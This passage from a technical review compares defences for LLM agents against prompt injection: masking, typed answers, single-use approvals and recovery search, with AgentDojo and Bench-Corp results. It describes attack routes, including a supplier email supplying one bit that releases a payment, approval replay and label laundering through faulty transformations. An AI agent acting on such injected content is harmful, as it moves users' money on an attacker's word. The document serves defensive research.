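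Siddiqui and colleagues tested two versions of their method in an agent setting. One retrieves relevant texts and adds them to the prompt, and the other uses a language model that predicts words partly from similar stored passages. Their baseline asks a model to predict the right label by introspection. The new method assigned a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but this doesn't show how many blocked tasks would then succeed.

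Zhong and colleagues object that finding the smallest sufficient set can require a model call for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. They estimate that a faster version, which searches over levels of the label order instead, still needs 16 to 64 extra calls for an order with four to six levels. They also point out that the method labels the model's answer but doesn't specify how labels continue through later tool calls.

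### How RTBAS masks irrelevant text

Zhong and colleagues designed RTBAS to do this during a run with one screening step per model reply. It divides the conversation into labeled regions, such as the sender and the text of an email. For each reply that may contain tool calls, it takes six steps:

1. A screener estimates which regions the reply will depend on.
2. The monitor joins the labels of those regions to get a label ℓ.
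3. It masks every region whose label is not at or below ℓ.
4. The model writes its tool calls from the remaining text.
5. If ℓ violates the policy for a call, the monitor asks the user.
6. After an approved or permitted call, the result receives the tool's own label joined with ℓ.

Suppose the user orders the payment of 1,080 euros after the agent has summarised Halden's email. The screener classifies the email as irrelevant, so ℓ is T and the monitor masks both the email and the summary. The model then writes the payment from the user's message and the directory. Step 3 keeps every trusted message, so an attacker can't remove the user's correction.

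One screener is a language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant regions. The other uses *attention scores*, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each piece of its input. A small open model computes the scores, and a neural network uses them to classify each region as relevant or not.

Using attention scores to lower labels would be unsafe without masking. With Claude as the agent, 44% of the scores for inputs that a call depended on fell below 0.2, as did most scores for irrelevant inputs. The trained network was right in 81% of test cases. A monitor that lowered labels on this basis would make many mistakes. With the masking in RTBAS, a mistake hides useful text or causes an unnecessary question.

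The paper's final algorithm probably contains a misprint. For the agent's closing message to the user, it prepares the masked conversation but passes the full one to the model, although the function's definition calls for the masked version. Code that followed the printed line could label a message T even though it was based on an attacker's email, and the model would receive it as trusted input on the next turn.

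### What RTBAS saved and cost

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it lowered task completion by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Under attack, the losses were less than 1% and 3%. The test skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user, so some failed tasks might have succeeded if a user had approved the calls. But the attention screener learned from 40 AgentDojo cases, which may have inflated its results on the same benchmark.

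In the privacy tasks, the screeners cut unnecessary requests but also missed some that were needed. A missed request doesn't mean RTBAS leaked data, because masking can make the agent continue without private details that the user might have agreed to share.

The screeners were less successful at identifying exactly which private data a call would disclose. The language model matched the hand-written labels 70% of the time. The attention screener matched them 57.3% of the time, barely more than the 56.7% achieved by assuming that every call disclosed everything.

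RTBAS roughly doubled both the price and the running time. On the banking tasks, the average price rose from 1.5 cents to 2.8 cents with attention and 3.2 cents with the language model. The time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 and 9.7 seconds, respectively.

### Typed answers from an isolated model

When untrusted data has to affect the agent's next step, a deployer can limit how much of it reaches the agent. FIDES lets the planner require an isolated model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. *Constrained decoding* enforces the format by preventing the model from producing anything else.

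Costa and colleagues add the data type to the label. A yes-or-no answer from an email gets the label (U, bool), and free text gets (U, string). The types have their own order, with bool lowest, then a list of options, then string. A policy can then accept (U, bool) for a sensitive call and reject (U, string).

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one, which is too little for an injected instruction or an account number. But 34 yes-or-no answers together can identify a ten-digit account number, because 2³⁴ is greater than 10¹⁰. The label won't show this accumulation, because the join of (U, bool) and (U, bool) is still (U, bool), so the policy needs a separate limit on the number of answers.

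The evaluation of FIDES left out constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Its effect on false positives is therefore unmeasured.

### When one bit decides a payment

Suppose the user types, "Pay Halden Paper 1,080 euros if its latest email confirms delivery." The planner hides the email and has the isolated model check whether the email confirms delivery. The model returns yes, the policy accepts (U, bool), and the agent pays the account on file.

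Halden delivered nothing, but it received 1,080 euros by writing one false sentence in an email. The email couldn't change the account or the amount, but it supplied the one bit that released the payment. If the user had typed 108,000 euros, the same bit would have released that amount. A limit on bits restricts how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but it doesn't limit the harm from the worst outcome.

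*SPA* would treat the payment as untrusted because its condition depends on the email. Accepting the bit gives up this protection but lets the user delegate a task that the strict policy would always block. This is reasonable only if the company would accept either outcome on the supplier's word alone.

*APPA* permits richer formats, including whole numbers within limits, but no free text. A branch could read an invoice and return an amount between 0 and 5,000 euros, while the account still came from the directory. The number carries about 12 bits, and a dishonest supplier would choose 5,000. The paper states that checking the format doesn't make the value true, and that the deployer decides whether to treat it as trusted. For the payments company this may still be a good rule, because it allows ordinary invoices and limits the possible loss to 5,000 euros per invoice.

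### Approving one exact call

A person can also endorse an untrusted value after checking it. Suppose an accountant compares Halden's invoice with the delivery note and marks the amount trusted. The payment can then run, but so can any later call that uses the amount, including a second payment that the accountant never considered.

A narrower approval covers one call with exact arguments and doesn't change any labels. Under *APPA*'s Theorem 6, a call that fails the label check can run only by using up an approval for that call, and the approval doesn't apply to later calls. The company can limit in advance what each approver may allow, and nothing the model writes can extend those limits. The approval must cover the actual argument values, such as the account and amount, because if it covered only a variable name, the variable's contents could change after the person agreed.

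Liu implements such an approval as a protected record containing the caller, the tool, a fingerprint of the request, an expiry time and a single-use random number. The runtime marks the number as used before the tool runs, and rechecks the caller's permission. When Liu removed the single-use check, one of 18 scripted attacks succeeded by replaying an old approval. ChainCaps issues similar single-use tokens.

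Neither mechanism shows that anyone examined the request. In a weaker configuration that relied on prompts and simple checks, a simulated operator who approved everything let 11 of the 18 attacks through. One who declined every high-risk prompt still let three attacks through, and the agent completed only 14 of 25 legitimate tasks. Single-use approvals therefore limit the damage from a careless decision but don't improve the decision itself. The labels remain sound because none of them change, but the safety of the approved call depends on the approver's judgment.

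### Finding a permitted route after a block

A blocked agent often tries again at random or gives up. *APPA* instead keeps the blocked call fixed and searches for changes that would allow it. It then offers the available routes to the agent or to a person. Theorem 5 identifies what can help:

| Reason for the block | What can remove it |
|---|---|
| The data is untrusted, or the recipient may not see it | approval of this call, a registered transformation such as removing personal details, or a definite label for an Unknown source |
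| A required earlier step is missing | completing that step, or a waiver |
| Something has already happened that may happen only once | a waiver |
| The call would raise the context label | accepting the higher label, or using a branch |

The theorem also shows that further reading can't remedy untrusted data, so once an agent has read Halden's email, looking up the directory again won't allow it to pay. The search would return approval by a finance manager as an option if the company had registered one.

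A branch helps only if the agent uses it before the taint spreads. When the agent first asks to read the email, *APPA* holds the call because reading it would raise the context label. The agent must then either accept the higher label or read the email in a branch.

The search always finishes because there are finitely many combinations of labels, recorded events and unmet requirements, and it visits each reachable one only once. If the registered steps contain a route, the search finds it. This guarantee doesn't cover a different call that would achieve the user's goal, or a change outside the model, such as a colleague granting new access. It also assumes the tool contracts and registered transformations are correct. A faulty transformation could give an attacker's text a trusted label, and the search would offer a route that uses this transformation as legitimate.

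### How much recovery helped

The paper's main test, Bench-Corp, has 20 office scenarios, such as reading a confidential file and later sending a routine message to the whole company. Agents using three models completed 88% to 90% of the tasks with *APPA*, and none of 600 runs contained a successful attack. Two further tests with GPT-5.6 Luna removed one recovery feature at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with a successful attack |
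|---|---|---|
| Permissive control | 90.5% | 33% |
| Full *APPA* | 88% | 0% |
| Without branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without recovery plans | 35% | 0% |

Enforcement was equally strict in the last three rows, so recovery accounts for most of the useful work. The two losses overlap, so they can't be added. The researchers also designed the scenarios around these features, and each percentage in the table is based on the same 20 designs, each used ten times.

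*APPA* had less favourable results on the second benchmark, AgentThreatBench, which comes from outside the project. In 720 runs, it again allowed no attacks, but it completed 64% to 77% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt, while unprotected agents completed 83% to 98%. Some of the difference comes from scoring, because three memory tasks usually failed when a correct answer lacked an exact phrase.

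The paper also reports much better results for *APPA* than for two versions of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and allowed attacks in 26% to 35% of runs. But the researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, including who may receive each record, so the comparison is weak evidence of what FIDES could do with suitable policies.

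### The methods compared

| Method | False positives saved | New trust required | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field labels and variables (FIDES) | 8 to 16 points more AgentDojo tasks completed than with a context label | correct label for every field | an extra model call for each question about hidden text; weaker models lose tasks |
| Handles (Liu) | all four harmless sequences that a session budget refused | correct source labels, and no other copy of the text | 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds per file copy, plus memory |
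| Fresh context | wrongly blocked scenarios fell from 45% to 20% in the ChainCaps test | nothing untrusted carried over without its label | the agent loses earlier context |
| Branches (*APPA*) | completion of 88% instead of 56.5% | correct labels on returned values | extra agent steps |
| Regeneration (Siddiqui and colleagues) | lower label than the baseline in over 85% of cases | correct labels on the inputs kept | 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six label levels |
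| Masking (RTBAS) | unnecessary requests fell from 30% of tasks to 8% or 16% | correct region labels | about twice the time and price |
| Typed answers (FIDES) | not measured | every permitted answer must be acceptable on a stranger's word | one isolated model call per answer |
| Single-use approval | any blocked call that the approver allows | the approver's judgement | a person's time for each call |
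| Recovery plans (*APPA*) | completion of 88% instead of 35% | correct contracts, transformations and limits on approvers | a search after each block, plus the steps it suggests |
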